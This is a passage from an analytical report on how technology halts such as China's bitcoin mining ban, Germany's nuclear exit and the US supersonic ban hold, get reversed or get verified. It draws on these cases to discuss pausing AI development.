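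When one use for adaptable chips ends, some owners move them to another, as miners of Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, did in September 2022. They had used graphics processors until the network switched, without any government order, to a system that needs no mining. The hashrates of other coins that people could mine with the same chips immediately rose by a total of about 30 percent of Ethereum's old hashrate. This figure is rough because a guess takes more computation for some coins than for others. Still, a government that banned one use of AI chips would have to expect owners to move some of them to another use, unless it also tracked the chips.

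### Did the ban make bitcoin dirtier?

In 2022, De Vries and colleagues combined Cambridge's map of mining with the average mix of power sources in each country. They estimated that the renewable share of the electricity used to mine bitcoin fell from 41.6 percent in 2020 to 25.1 percent in August 2021. By their estimate, carbon emissions per kilowatt-hour rose 17 percent, from 478 to 558 grams. Miners had lost access to hydropower in Sichuan and Yunnan, and many of those who moved to Kazakhstan were now using electricity from old, inefficient plants that burn hard coal.

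The estimate is of a 17 percent rise in emissions per unit of electricity, but Fortune's headline for Tully's article presented it as a 17 percent rise in emissions. Total emissions also depend on how much electricity miners used, so they would still fall if miners used at least 15 percent less. George and colleagues found a large net fall in electricity use across China and the United States. Both results can be true, since mining could have fallen for a while even as its power became dirtier.

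De Vries and colleagues estimated the network's electricity demand at 13.4 GW in August 2021, slightly above the figure for May. Yet Cambridge's data imply a hashrate of about 121 EH/s that month, a quarter lower than in May. Both figures could be right only if the machines still running were much less efficient than the ones that had stopped.

The studies also differ in how they count hydropower. De Vries and colleagues gave each miner the average emissions of the local grid, so a mine in Yunnan, where over 80 percent of electricity is renewable, looked clean. George and colleagues measured which power plants produced less when the mines closed, and in Yunnan those were fossil-fuel plants. The dams kept running, and other customers used their electricity. On this view, the Yunnan mine had never been as clean as it looked, because it used hydropower that would otherwise have replaced coal.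 Two large dams opened in Sichuan and Yunnan at about the time of the ban, which makes the result for those provinces less certain, but fossil generation also fell in Xinjiang and Inner Mongolia, where hydropower capacity had hardly changed. De Vries and colleagues acknowledged that the second method could give quite different results, but said they lacked the data on individual mines to use it.

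The estimate also relied on an unlucky month, August 2021, when the map showed no mining in China at all. If some miners were still running on Sichuan's summer hydropower behind foreign IP addresses, renewable power use fell less than estimated. *Bitcoin's Carbon Footprint Revisited* (2023) notes that the investment firm CoinShares also thought the effect was milder than most estimates suggested, and that the ban had mainly evened out emissions over the year by ending miners' seasonal moves.

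The electricity records are better evidence of the ban's total effect on emissions than a map that miners had reason to falsify. George and colleagues estimate that the ban cut China's carbon emissions by about 0.35 percent, and that the increase in the United States offset only part of this cut. They can't say what happened in Kazakhstan, where de Vries and colleagues saw the worst damage.

### Why mining came back

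Xinjiang has more electricity than it can use or send elsewhere. A miner who started there in late 2024 told Reuters, in the story carried by GulfBase, that people mine to use power that cannot leave the region, and that new projects were under construction. A source at a mining-machine maker attributed the mining to local governments that were short of money and had spare electricity and computing capacity after investing too much in data centres. A local government in that position gains from almost any paying customer, while the benefits of the ban, such as lower national emissions and less financial risk, go mostly to the rest of the country.

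Sales of mining machines suggest that the revival was substantial. Canaan, the world's second-largest maker of bitcoin mining machines, earned 2.8 percent of its revenue in China in 2022 and 30.3 percent in 2024. A source told Reuters that the share passed 50 percent in the second quarter of 2025. American tariffs caused part of that jump by disrupting Canaan's sales in the United States. But Canaan's machines have few uses except mining, so at least some of its Chinese buyers presumably meant to break the ban or sell to people who would.

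China enforced its mining ban unevenly. Xinjiang covers about a sixth of the country, and much of the region is desert and mountain. TheMinerMag's *Bitcoin's Shadow Hash in Xinjiang, China* (2025) reported that brokers had been shipping large batches of machines there all year. Unconfirmed anonymous posts described raids and the seizure of hundreds of thousands of machines. Officials seem to have tolerated remote mines whose owners kept quiet, according to TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Network Shrugs off China Crackdown*. Harper (2025), in *China BTC miners shut down roughly 1.3 GW in Xinjiang*, asserts that favouritism toward people close to the Communist Party allowed some mining to continue, but names no case. A hard push in 2021 followed by years of looser control is typical of campaign-style enforcement.

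Miners' expectations probably contributed to the revival. Liu Honglin, the founder of a Chinese law firm, told Reuters that the government would gradually loosen its policy because "you simply cannot stop such activities completely". Miners who expect this loosening have reason to build now, like the people in Kydland and Prescott's example who build on a flood plain because they expect the government to protect them later. Beijing had also become more favorable toward some digital currencies, and Hong Kong had passed a law to regulate them.

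### The Xinjiang shutdown of December 2025

In December 2025 inspectors targeted bitcoin mines in Xinjiang, but estimates of how much mining they shut down differ by a factor of five. Jack Jianping Kong, a former co-chair of Canaan, wrote on social media that the world's hashrate had dropped by about 100 EH/s in a day and that at least 400,000 machines had shut down in China. Industry sources gave Harper the same hashrate figure and said the central government had ordered a long inspection. Harper estimated the lost power demand at 1.3 to 1.63 GW. One executive thought the closures might involve as many as 500,000 machines and 2 GW.

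TheEnergyMag estimated about 20 EH/s by looking at individual pools. The largest falls that day, about 200 EH/s in total, were at two pools that mainly serve North America, where miners had cut their power use because of a cold snap. Large pools with Chinese origins fell by about 100 EH/s in total, but they have members all over the world, and most of these pools had recovered within four days. Only SpiderPool stayed about 20 EH/s below its earlier level.

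The figures behind the higher estimate are hard to reconcile. For 400,000 machines to produce 100 EH/s, each would have to make 250 trillion guesses a second, slightly more than an Antminer S21 makes, but Harper's power figures assume the much slower S19. The lower estimate fits Hashrate Index's figures for China, which fell from 145 EH/s in late 2025 to 125 EH/s in January, although its analysts would have known about the reports from Xinjiang when they made the January estimate.

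Still, 20 EH/s may understate the inspectors' initial effect. TheEnergyMag acknowledges that some miners may have switched off for a few days and returned once the inspectors had left. Such a shutdown may have been large, but in the pool data it would look just like the brief dip caused by the American weather. Both accounts agree that the probable trigger was miners showing off their sites on Chinese social media.

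Philpot attributes the further decline in China's hashrate, to 115 EH/s by the third quarter of 2026, to continued enforcement in Xinjiang, but the fall in bitcoin's price could explain the decline without it. The price had halved since October 2025, and the world's hashrate had fallen by about 12 percent from its peak as owners of older machines stopped mining. China's hashrate fell by 8 percent after January, so its share of the total rose slightly.

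### Halts in other places

Kazakhstan at first welcomed the Chinese miners, but it began to run short of electricity after its hashrate peaked at 27.31 EH/s in October 2021. The government raised taxes on mining and pursued unregistered miners. It later rationed miners' power and required them to sell some of their coins through the country's financial centre. By the third quarter of 2026 the hashrate had fallen to about 15 EH/s, and Kazakhstan had dropped out of the world's top ten. Together with falling profits, these restrictions cut mining almost in half over nearly five years, without a national ban. The government has now changed direction again, with a decree that offers miners tax exemptions.

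New York State's halt was much narrower. In 2022 it imposed a two-year moratorium on new air permits for fossil-fuel power plants that supply cryptocurrency mines on site. The aim was to stop miners from reviving old plants, and de Vries and colleagues report that environmentalists had feared this would happen to 30 of them. A pause like this is easy to enforce because a power plant needs a permit to operate and can't move to another state, such as Texas. But the moratorium didn't restrict other mining, including by miners who bought electricity from the grid.

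Ethiopia froze new mining permits in mid-2025 and let existing mines continue. Its hashrate has since slipped from a peak of about 27.5 EH/s to 23 EH/s, still higher than a year earlier. In Venezuela, which reaffirmed a total ban in May 2026 during a power shortage, the hashrate rose from about 5 to 6 EH/s in one quarter. The Venezuelan ban seems to be a way of deciding who may mine. Philpot's source there says that the state itself does most of the mining, with power that the grid can't use, while the police pursue private miners who draw on the household supply.

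### Which aims the Chinese ban met

The ban met some of Beijing's stated goals better than others. Beijing wanted to save energy, and it did for at least two years. The mining provinces sent 14 percent more electricity to the rest of the country, although new dams supplied some of that. China's carbon emissions also fell. The emissions that moved abroad reduce the benefit to the climate, but they don't count against China's national target.

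The financial aims are harder to judge. Officials feared speculation and the illegal movement of money out of the country. Closing mines does little to curb speculation, because Chinese investors can buy coins mined in Texas. The rules for banks and exchanges matter far more. But mining offers a way around currency controls, since a miner can pay for electricity in yuan and sell the coins abroad for dollars. If Hashrate Index is roughly right, people in China still earn about an eighth of new bitcoins, so that route remains open to those who can find power and avoid attention.

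Beijing never promised to stop bitcoin mining elsewhere, and it gave up its lead to the United States. If China had been trying to hold back a dangerous technology worldwide, the ban would have failed within about six months, when the network regained its former computing power. Repealing the ban now would not bring all the miners back, because many have built large sites in other countries.

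## How later governments undo a halt

China never repealed its ban on bitcoin mining, yet much of the mining came back. In Germany, by contrast, parliament set a timetable for closing the country's nuclear reactors in 2002 and changed it in 2010, 2011 and 2022, but none of the closed reactors has restarted, even under a chancellor who regrets the phase-out.

The legal rank of a halt determines who must agree to end it. A president can replace an executive policy alone, as successive administrations did with the rules on gain-of-function research. Repealing a statute takes a majority in the legislature. Austrian voters narrowly rejected a finished nuclear plant in 1978, and in 1999 parliament put the country's ban on nuclear power into constitutional law, which only a two-thirds majority can change.

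Ordinary laws can also last a long time. The economist Zach Freitas-Groff studied policies that American voters decided by narrow margins in state referendums. About 60 percent ended within a few decades, but the rest were still in force after a century.

Over time, a halt changes what a later government must do to end it. Owners dismantle their plants, and skilled staff retire or find other work. Competitors take over the market and demolition firms sign long contracts, so both would lose from a restart. A government that could once have ended the halt with a vote may now have to persuade investors to spend billions.

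### Germany's changing timetable

In 2001 a government of Social Democrats (SPD) and Greens agreed with the big power companies to close Germany's 19 nuclear plants. The law that followed in April 2002 banned new plants and gave each existing one a quota of electricity to generate, enough for an average life of 32 years, according to *The nuclear phase-out in Germany* by BASE, the federal office for nuclear waste safety. Because the law set quotas rather than closing dates, an operator could keep a reactor open longer by running it less, perhaps until a friendlier government took office.

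A coalition of conservatives and liberals under Angela Merkel took office in 2009. In December 2010 parliament enlarged the quotas, calling nuclear power a "bridging technology" on the way to renewable energy, but left the ban on new plants in place.

The extension lasted eight months. On 14 March 2011, three days after the Fukushima nuclear disaster began in Japan, Merkel's government announced a three-month safety review and took the oldest reactors off the grid. On 30 June parliament voted to end nuclear power, this time with the SPD and the Greens joining the governing parties in support. The new law cancelled the extra quotas and closed eight reactors permanently. According to BASE, it also set a shutdown date for each of the others, so operators could no longer gain time by running them slowly.

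Companies had already invested in their plants because of the 2010 extension. The Constitutional Court ruled in 2016 that the state owed them compensation for some of that wasted spending and for some electricity quotas they could no longer use. In 2021 the government agreed to pay about 2.4 billion euros.

Germany's last three nuclear reactors, Emsland, Isar 2 and Neckarwestheim 2, were due to close at the end of 2022. After Russia's invasion of Ukraine caused an energy crisis, parliament voted by 375 to 216, with 70 abstentions, to let them run until 15 April 2023, according to BASE's *The debate on a lifetime extension for nuclear power plants*. The amendment allowed no fresh fuel, and the operators shut the reactors down on that date.

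In January 2011, German law allowed nuclear reactors to run into the 2030s. Within months, the chancellor who had extended their lives reversed the decision, and no court or second chamber stopped her.

### Why the reactors stayed shut

Germany's conservatives (CDU/CSU) saw early on that dismantling nuclear plants would limit their choices. While in opposition, they asked the government to stop dismantling the last three plants until a newly elected government could decide whether to restart them, according to Regensburger Nachrichten's *Union will den Rückbau der Atomkraftwerke stoppen*. The work went ahead, and all three plants received their dismantling licences between April 2023 and September 2024, according to the Bundestag's *Bundesregierung äußert sich zum Stand des AKW-Rückbaus* (2026).

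The conservatives returned to power in May 2025, in coalition with the SPD. Their economy minister, Katherina Reiche, ruled out a return to conventional reactors on taking office, though she has since called the exit a "huge mistake" (World Nuclear News, *German energy minister calls nuclear phase-out 'huge mistake'*). She said that companies would need confidence lasting beyond one parliament, and that the industry felt "a great deal of scepticism that a positive decision could be permanent" (Clean Energy Wire, *Germany's new energy minister rules out return to conventional nuclear*). The repeated changes of law that made the exit look fragile in 2010 now help to protect it, because investors also doubt that a reversal would last.

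In March 2026 Chancellor Friedrich Merz said he regretted Germany's nuclear exit but called it "irreversible" (Brussels Signal, *Merz says Germany’s nuclear phaseout ‘irreversible’ but experts disagree*, 2026). The obstacle is partly political. The SPD opposes a return, and DW notes that a majority for one would need votes from the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD), with which Merz refuses to work. In April 2026 parliament referred to committee an AfD motion to stop dismantling reactors and appoint experts to plan a restart. In May the conservatives voted against it in committee, along with the SPD, the Greens and the Left.

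The Bundestag committee's report, *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Umwelt, Klimaschutz, Naturschutz und nukleare Sicherheit* (2026), also records a dispute about cost. The AfD cited an industry association, KernD, which thought the most recently closed plants could restart in about three years for 1 to 3 billion euros each. It also cited a study by the Radiant Energy Group, a Chicago consultancy, which estimated that restoring about 12 GW would cost some 18 billion euros, or 1.5 billion per gigawatt. The Greens objected that these figures came from lobby groups and not from the plants' operators. They cited the French reactor Flamanville 3 as a warning, because its cost had risen from 3.3 to 23.7 billion euros. That reactor produces about 1.6 GW, so its cost per gigawatt was roughly ten times Radiant's estimate for the German restarts.

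Restarting the reactors could therefore cost several times the estimates and still be cheaper than building a new one at French costs. But the Greens mainly argued that so much had been removed from the German sites that a restart would amount to new construction. The SPD said that crews at some plants had begun dismantling the reactor vessels. Crews blew up the cooling towers at Gundremmingen in Bavaria in October 2025.

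Former plant managers disagree that it is too late. World Nuclear News' *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants* (2026) reported that a group of them wrote to Merz in June 2026 to say that reactivation was technically feasible. They argued that sites, components and experienced people were still available, and that companies abroad were running similar reactors. Bavaria's environment ministry, in *Rückbau und Möglichkeit der Reaktivierung der bayerischen Atomkraftwerke* (2025), counted about 220 staff still at Isar 2 two years after it closed, but staff dismantling a reactor don't necessarily have the licences or recent practice to run one.

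The managers conceded that the existing operators had no interest in restarting under current rules. Those companies hold valid dismantling licences, and in 2017 they paid about 24 billion euros into a public fund in return for the state taking over storage of their waste. Markus Krebber, who runs the power company RWE, said its reactors were harder to revive than the one at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which closed in 2019 and which its owner is now bringing back. That plant had been "fully mothballed", he said in remarks reported by S&P Global.

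Calling the halt "irreversible" therefore overstates the engineering problem. Dismantling has made a restart more expensive every year and has given companies a say in a decision that parliament used to make alone. The legal ban also remains. The government confirmed in a written answer to parliament, *Genehmigung zur Errichtung und zu dem Betrieb von Anlagen zur Spaltung* (Bundesregierung, 2026), that nobody may receive a licence for a reactor that generates electricity commercially, even if a factory uses all the power itself.

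According to KernD's *Rückkehr zur Kernenergie* (2026), Reiche would like Germany to use small modular reactors, which manufacturers hope to mass-produce, but still rejects the old plants. Experts in her ministry reportedly consider these small reactors not yet ready for the market, according to n-tv's *Reiches Fachleute zweifeln offenbar an Mini-AKW* (2026). Krebber has said that a private company can't currently invest in them because no supplier will commit to a fixed price and construction time.

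A country can lose the capacity to build a technology without banning it. In *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, an essay for AI Impacts, Jeffrey Heninger argues that American safety regulation made new reactors uneconomic from the late 1970s. He adds that innovation tends to happen in a few places that are hard to build up, so when regulation destroys one, the innovation seldom just moves abroad. When American companies began building reactors again in 2013, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, the two units took years longer than planned and cost more than twice the original estimate. Lost experience was probably one reason, along with a new design and the bankruptcy of its supplier.

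### Taiwan and Belgium

Taiwan wrote its exit from nuclear power into the Electricity Act in January 2017, with a deadline of 2025. Nearly 60 percent of those who voted in a 2018 referendum wanted to scrap the deadline, and the legislature deleted it the following year. The reactors closed on schedule anyway. Each had a 40-year licence, and an operator had to apply for an extension years before the licence ran out, so a government that wanted the exit only had to let the licences expire.

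Taiwan's last reactor, at the Maanshan plant, shut on 17 May 2025. Four days earlier the opposition-controlled legislature had voted to allow licence extensions of up to 20 years, including for plants whose licences had already expired. In August about 4.3 million people voted to restart Maanshan and 1.5 million voted against. The proposal failed because the yes votes had to reach a quarter of the electorate, or about 5 million.

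The government then began to reconsider its policy. In November 2025 the economics ministry accepted an assessment by Taipower, the state utility, that restarting the Maanshan plant was feasible. Taipower still had to inspect the plant and get approval from the nuclear safety regulator. A restart was an option because the plant had only just closed and because Taipower, as a state company, can pursue a project that a private company might consider too risky.

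Belgium repealed its nuclear phase-out while some reactors were still running. A 2003 law had banned new reactors and required existing ones to close after 40 years. Later governments postponed several closures, and in May 2025 parliament voted for repeal by 102 to 8, with 31 abstentions. The German anti-nuclear group .ausgestrahlt noted that the vote allowed longer operation and even new plants, at least in theory.

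Four Belgian reactors were running on the day of the vote, and two closed before the end of the year. Their owner, the French company Engie, had long planned for the closures and didn't want to continue. The other two, Doel 4 and Tihange 3, may run until 2035 under an agreement that predates the repeal. To get that agreement, the Belgian state had to take a half share in the two reactors and limit what Engie would pay for nuclear waste. Here too, restarting reactors that had already closed depended on how far dismantling had gone. In the German committee debate of May 2026, the AfD said that Belgium had stopped dismantling them.

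### Supersonic flight over land

The American ban on civil supersonic flight over land has lasted since 1973 despite having much weaker legal protection than Germany's exit. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) imposed the ban by regulation and can repeal it without a vote in Congress. Aircraft flying faster than sound create shock waves that people on the ground hear as sonic booms. In 1964 the government tested public tolerance by producing more than 1,200 booms over Oklahoma City in six months. About a quarter of the residents surveyed said they could not learn to live with them.

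Supersonic airliners were already in trouble before the United States banned civil supersonic flight over land, so their absence from American skies is hard to credit to the ban alone. Congress stopped funding an American design in 1971. In January 1973 Pan Am and TWA gave up their options to buy Concorde, the British and French supersonic airliner, and the FAA issued its final rule that spring. The airlines may have expected the rule, since the FAA had proposed it in 1970. They also had to consider that Concorde carried only about 100 passengers and burned several times as much fuel per person as a jumbo jet.

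Routes where the ban didn't apply give better evidence of demand. Concorde could fly at full speed over the Atlantic, between some of the richest cities in the world. Only 14 Concordes entered airline service, all with British Airways and Air France, and the last retired in 2003. The Soviet Union allowed its supersonic airliner, the Tu-144, to fly over land. It made 55 passenger flights between Moscow and Alma-Ata before Aeroflot withdrew it in 1978, but it was unreliable, so its record is an imperfect test of demand.

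Economics would probably have kept the supersonic aircraft of the 1970s rare even without the ban. The ban may have mattered more for their successors. It ruled out routes such as New York to Los Angeles, and because it limited speed rather than noise, it applied even to aircraft with a quieter boom. In January 2025 the American company Boom Supersonic flew a small test aircraft faster than sound without an audible boom on the ground, at a height and speed at which the atmosphere bent the shock wave upward.

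President Trump ordered the FAA on 6 June 2025 to repeal the speed limit within 180 days and set an interim standard based on noise. He also told the agency to propose a permanent noise standard within 18 months and finish it within 24, by June 2027. An executive order can't repeal a federal regulation by itself, so the FAA has to make a new rule, which opponents can challenge in court. The old limit applies until the repeal takes effect. A later administration could restore the limit through the same process, so a manufacturer that needs a decade to develop an airliner has some of the same doubts as German power companies. A bill introduced in Congress in 2025 would give supersonic flight a firmer legal basis.

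### What happens when a pause ends

Some people who worry about AI are more afraid of what happens when a pause ends than of the pause collapsing. If a pause stops work on a technology while its inputs keep improving, such as the chips that train AI models, developers can use several years of improvements at once when the pause ends. This stored-up potential is called overhang. Progress might then jump, leaving researchers and the public less time to adapt to each new capability than if there had been no pause.

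Heninger looked for precedents in 135 records of how the cost and output of various technologies changed over time, and in 21 AI Impacts case studies of sudden progress. Heninger searched several hundred graphs for steady growth, a pause, and then rapid growth back to the old trend. When a graph showed this pattern, Heninger checked whether something outside the technology had caused the pause and whether better inputs had driven the recovery. Heninger also considered technologies that governments had banned and later fully legalised.

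The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 as industry turned to war and, apart from one record in 1947, didn't resume until 1963. In the meantime, engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft. Once drivers could get them, the record rose very fast for two years, then stalled again just short of its earlier trend.

Optical cables fitted the expected curve better, but their progress paused because engineers needed three improvements to work together before they could advance. Progress in particle accelerators also slowed as designs reached their limits and sped up as new ones replaced them. Neither case resembles a government halt. The United States did ban alcohol from 1920 to 1933, but Heninger found no usable figures for production costs before or after the ban. Americans drank less after the ban than before it, which doesn't suggest that prices suddenly fell.

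The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s may be another case of rapid catch-up after a halt. They restricted warships while aircraft kept improving, and the United States then built aircraft carriers very quickly during the Second World War. Heninger examined the total tonnage of each navy and saw a possible catch-up in the American fleet, and perhaps the Italian one, but not in those of the other great powers. The tonnage figures were also unreliable, in places apparently by a factor of ten. And the United States would have built many carriers for the war with Japan even if no treaty had restricted it earlier.

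Heninger concluded that catch-up growth after a pause is at least uncommon, and suggested why. Governments tend to extend temporary bans or replace them with other restrictions. Investors lose interest in a halted field, and students choose different careers. A halt can also slow progress in the technology's inputs if the halted industry was their main customer. Makers of record-breaking cars bought almost none of the world's jet engines, but AI developers buy a large share of advanced chips, so a halt to AI could slow chip development too. In nuclear power, a full recovery to the falling trend of American construction costs in the mid-1960s would make reactors about a million times cheaper, while even enthusiasts for deregulation hope for a factor of ten.

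This is reasonable evidence against treating overhang as the normal result of a pause. It is much weaker evidence about pauses that end on a fixed date while the inputs keep improving, because the search found hardly any of them. The land speed record came closest to those conditions, and it did jump. If a pause stopped only the training of larger AI models, companies would still buy chips to run their existing models, so demand for chips might fall less than Heninger expects.

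The size of any jump also depends on expectations, as building did in Kydland and Prescott's flood plain example. Companies that expect a pause to end on time can have new designs ready the day it ends. A government that wants to keep a pause temporary can limit the jump by lifting the pause in stages. American biologists did something similar with research that combined DNA from different organisms. In 1974, a committee of the National Academy of Sciences called for a halt to certain experiments of this kind. The next year, a conference at Asilomar in California replaced the halt with guidelines that still ruled out some experiments and set safety conditions for the rest. Regulators later relaxed many of those conditions as researchers gained experience with the work.

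## How a rival comes to believe a halt

While American biologists were deciding how to lift their pause on combining DNA from different organisms, the Soviet Union was secretly building a weapons programme around the same methods, despite having signed a treaty against biological weapons in 1972. The United States had destroyed its own stockpile by then and kept its halt, but it failed to convince its rival. Soviet weapons scientists heard from their superiors that the American work was continuing. The Soviet violation went unexposed for well over a decade.

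### An American halt that Moscow doubted

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and limit its research to defences such as vaccines. The country had a weapons laboratory, a test site, a production plant and a stockpile of agents for use against people and crops (Tucker and Mahan, 2009, *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program*). The agents didn't keep for long, so the Army replaced them every year. Destroying the stockpile was therefore weaker evidence of a halt than it looked, because a country that kept its plant and staff could soon have replaced it.

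Leitenberg recounts in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that the stockpile was gone by the end of 1972 and the government was converting the facilities to other uses. American and foreign journalists watched the destruction. Zilinskas (2016) writes in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that four Soviet officials visited former weapons buildings in August 1972 that were due to become cancer laboratories. The conversion had hardly begun, so the visitors saw the buildings much as the Army had left them. Their leader, the health minister Boris Petrovsky, complained that the visit was superficial.

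A longer tour might not have helped. The KGB, the Soviet security service, told the country's weapons scientists that the United States was still doing offensive research. The usual explanation was that the US government had closed its own laboratories and moved the work to universities and companies, which no visit to a government laboratory could disprove.

The United States had also damaged its own credibility. In the late 1960s it ran a covert deception campaign that falsely suggested it had a secret biological weapons programme, according to *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the Federation of American Scientists' summary of a book by Leitenberg and Zilinskas. The book calls the campaign "a horrendous mistake" and suggests that it reinforced Soviet disbelief. In 1970 an American military journal published an article on hypothetical future weapons. Zilinskas thinks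 Soviet officers assumed it had official approval, because such an article in the Soviet press almost always would have.

Soviet officials seem to have expanded production of an anthrax weapon because they wrongly thought the Americans were doing the same, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). But other motives for the programme probably mattered more than disbelief in the American halt. Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known from raw reports that the American weapons were gone. Military intelligence routinely exaggerated American capabilities, which helped to win funding for new weapons. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the leadership, wanted money for Soviet biology, which had fallen far behind the West, and saw that the leaders would pay for weapons more readily than for medicines. The General Staff also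 feared war with the United States and China.

Nixon's decision may even have helped the Soviet officers who considered biological weapons useless, since the Americans had apparently reached the same conclusion. A more convincing American halt might have strengthened their case, but it wouldn't have removed Ovchinnikov's need for money or the fear of China. The Soviet records remain secret, so outsiders can't tell how much each motive mattered.

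### A treaty without inspectors

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of biological weapons but not their possession. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention sought to eliminate them (Meselson, Kaplan and Mokulsky, 1991, *Verification of Biological and Toxin Weapons Disarmament*). Britain had proposed the treaty, and the Soviet Union opposed it until 1971. The final text did not provide for inspections, which the Soviet Union would not have accepted. A country that suspected a breach could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

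The United States gave up little by signing the Biological Weapons Convention, because it had already renounced the weapons. Secrecy let the Soviet Union sign and cheat. Five military sites and nearly 50 other institutes and plants took part in its programme, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology. Many worked under the cover of health, agriculture or a supposedly civilian pharmaceutical organisation called Biopreparat. Satellite photographs can't show whether the people inside a building are making vaccines or weapons.

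FAS reports that American intelligence on the programme was thin before 1972 and often of doubtful value for the rest of the decade. In April 1979, an outbreak of anthrax killed more than 60 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. American officials suspected a leak from a military laboratory there. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, which was possible because anthrax also occurs naturally in livestock. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson at first found the Soviet account plausible. When he and his colleagues were finally able to investigate in the city in 1992, they found that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. Independent investigators with the same access in 1979 could probably have settled the question within months.

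The West learned much more when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. American and British leaders used his information to challenge the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, and in January 1991 their experts visited four sites. Long negotiations over access had given Soviet officials time to clean up, and they barred the visitors from important laboratories at one site. The case had become persuasive only with an insider's evidence. The world also learned of the first gene-edited babies from an insider, the scientist who made them.

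In 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the Soviet Union had run an offensive programme in violation of the convention. That September, Russia, Britain and the United States issued a joint statement, published by FAS, in which Russia said it had ended offensive research, halved the staff of its military biological programmes and cut their research funding by 30 percent. Those cuts were poor evidence of a halt, because an outsider couldn't tell without seeing the laboratories whether the remaining staff were doing permitted defensive work.

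In a statement carried by FAS, Washington announced that the United States, Britain and Russia would work out visits to military sites "on a reciprocal basis". Those visits never took place. A British minister told Parliament in 1994 that British and American experts had visited five non-military sites in Russia (Hansard, 1994). Five years later another minister put the number at four (Hansard, 1999). The later answer omits a visit in November 1992, which may explain the difference.

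Under Vladimir Putin, Russia withdrew the admission and now says that the Soviet programme was purely defensive. NTI's *Russia Biological Overview* still reports considerable uncertainty about how much of the old capability Russia dismantled. The admission established that the Soviet Union had cheated without showing that Russia had stopped.

### The test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in November 1958 without signing a treaty. Radioactive fallout from atmospheric tests had alarmed people around the world. In March 1958 the Soviet Union, which had just finished a series of tests, announced that it would stop and called on the other two to follow. The United States and Britain went ahead with tests they were about to begin. Over the summer, scientists from both sides met in Geneva and concluded that a network of about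 180 monitoring posts could detect all but small explosions. President Dwight Eisenhower then offered to suspend American tests for a year from 31 October, when talks on a permanent ban would open. All three countries tested heavily before that date, and the last Soviet explosions came a few days after it.

The moratorium on nuclear testing consisted of parallel announcements that each government could withdraw. At the end of 1959, Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing but promised to give notice first. The Soviet government said it would not resume unless the Western powers did. France, which had never joined, tested its first nuclear bomb in February 1960.

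The Soviet Union ended the moratorium on 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, only about two days after announcing its decision. Dozens of explosions followed within weeks, including the largest in history. A series of that size takes months to prepare, so the Soviet Union must have begun preparing while its diplomats were still negotiating a ban in Geneva. The United States answered with an underground test two weeks later but did not test in the atmosphere again until April 1962.

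President John F. Kennedy said afterward that the United States would never again offer an "uninspected moratorium". But inspectors looking for secret explosions might have found none. No good evidence has emerged that the Soviet Union tested in secret during the moratorium, and it left openly. The Americans had lacked early warning that the Soviets were preparing to resume testing. Inspectors would have needed access to weapons laboratories and test sites to provide that warning, far more access than they needed to detect an explosion.

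Negotiators then disagreed about underground tests, which can look like small earthquakes on a seismograph. The United States and Britain wanted to send inspectors to examine suspicious tremors. The Soviet Union argued that compulsory inspections would be a form of espionage, as Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* documents in its appendix. A 1963 American government paper acknowledged that access to Soviet territory might yield information about targets. By then the two sides had agreed in principle to some inspections but not on the number. The Soviet Union would accept two or three a year, and the United States had come down to seven.

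The Limited Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space but allowed them underground. Other countries could detect the banned tests from outside, so each side could check the other without sending inspectors across a border. A party that wanted to leave had to give three months' notice, which the moratorium had not required. The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did little to stop the development of new weapons, because testing moved underground. Both superpowers conducted most of their nuclear tests after signing it.

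### South Africa's missing weapons

South Africa had secretly built six nuclear weapons and was working on a seventh when F. W. de Klerk became president in 1989. He decided that year to dismantle the six, and the work lasted until 1991, though the magazine Asterisk dates the dismantling to 1989. The country's reasons for having the weapons were disappearing as Cuban troops left nearby Angola and the Cold War ended, and de Klerk wanted to restore South Africa's normal relations with the world.

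The government closed the plant that had enriched the uranium. Workers took the weapons apart, melted down the uranium and returned it to the state's nuclear corporation. In 1991 South Africa joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and declared its nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes. It did not mention that some of the material had come from bombs. De Klerk told parliament about the weapons only in March 1993. By then officials had destroyed the designs and most of the other technical papers.

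South Africa had kept to its halt for almost two years without announcing it or admitting to having had the weapons. Outsiders who suspected a weapons programme couldn't know that it had ended. Destroying the papers made it harder for anyone to rebuild the weapons or sell the designs, but it removed evidence that inspectors would have wanted.

The inspectors relied mainly on accounting for the uranium. Using the enrichment plant's old operating records, they calculated how much weapons-grade material it could have made and compared the result with what South Africa had declared. The first calculations did not appear to match the declaration, but the inspectors narrowed the gap by studying the plant's history and waste. After de Klerk's announcement, weapons specialists joined the team. They interviewed former staff, examined surviving records and equipment, and checked the account of how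 workers had dismantled each device. They also watched as South Africa made two underground test shafts in the Kalahari desert unusable.

The IAEA found no indication that South Africa's declared inventory was incomplete or that its weapons programme had not ended. That is a strong finding, but it doesn't prove that nothing was missing, because measurements of a plant's output are never exact. If inspectors could establish total production to within 5 percent, the uncertainty would be about a third of one weapon for a programme with enough material for seven (7 × 0.05 = 0.35), and 50 weapons for a programme with enough for 1,000. Inspectors could therefore be much more confident about South Africa than about a superpower that offered the same access. Even so, the IAEA did not conclude until 2010 that all of South Africa's nuclear material was in peaceful use.

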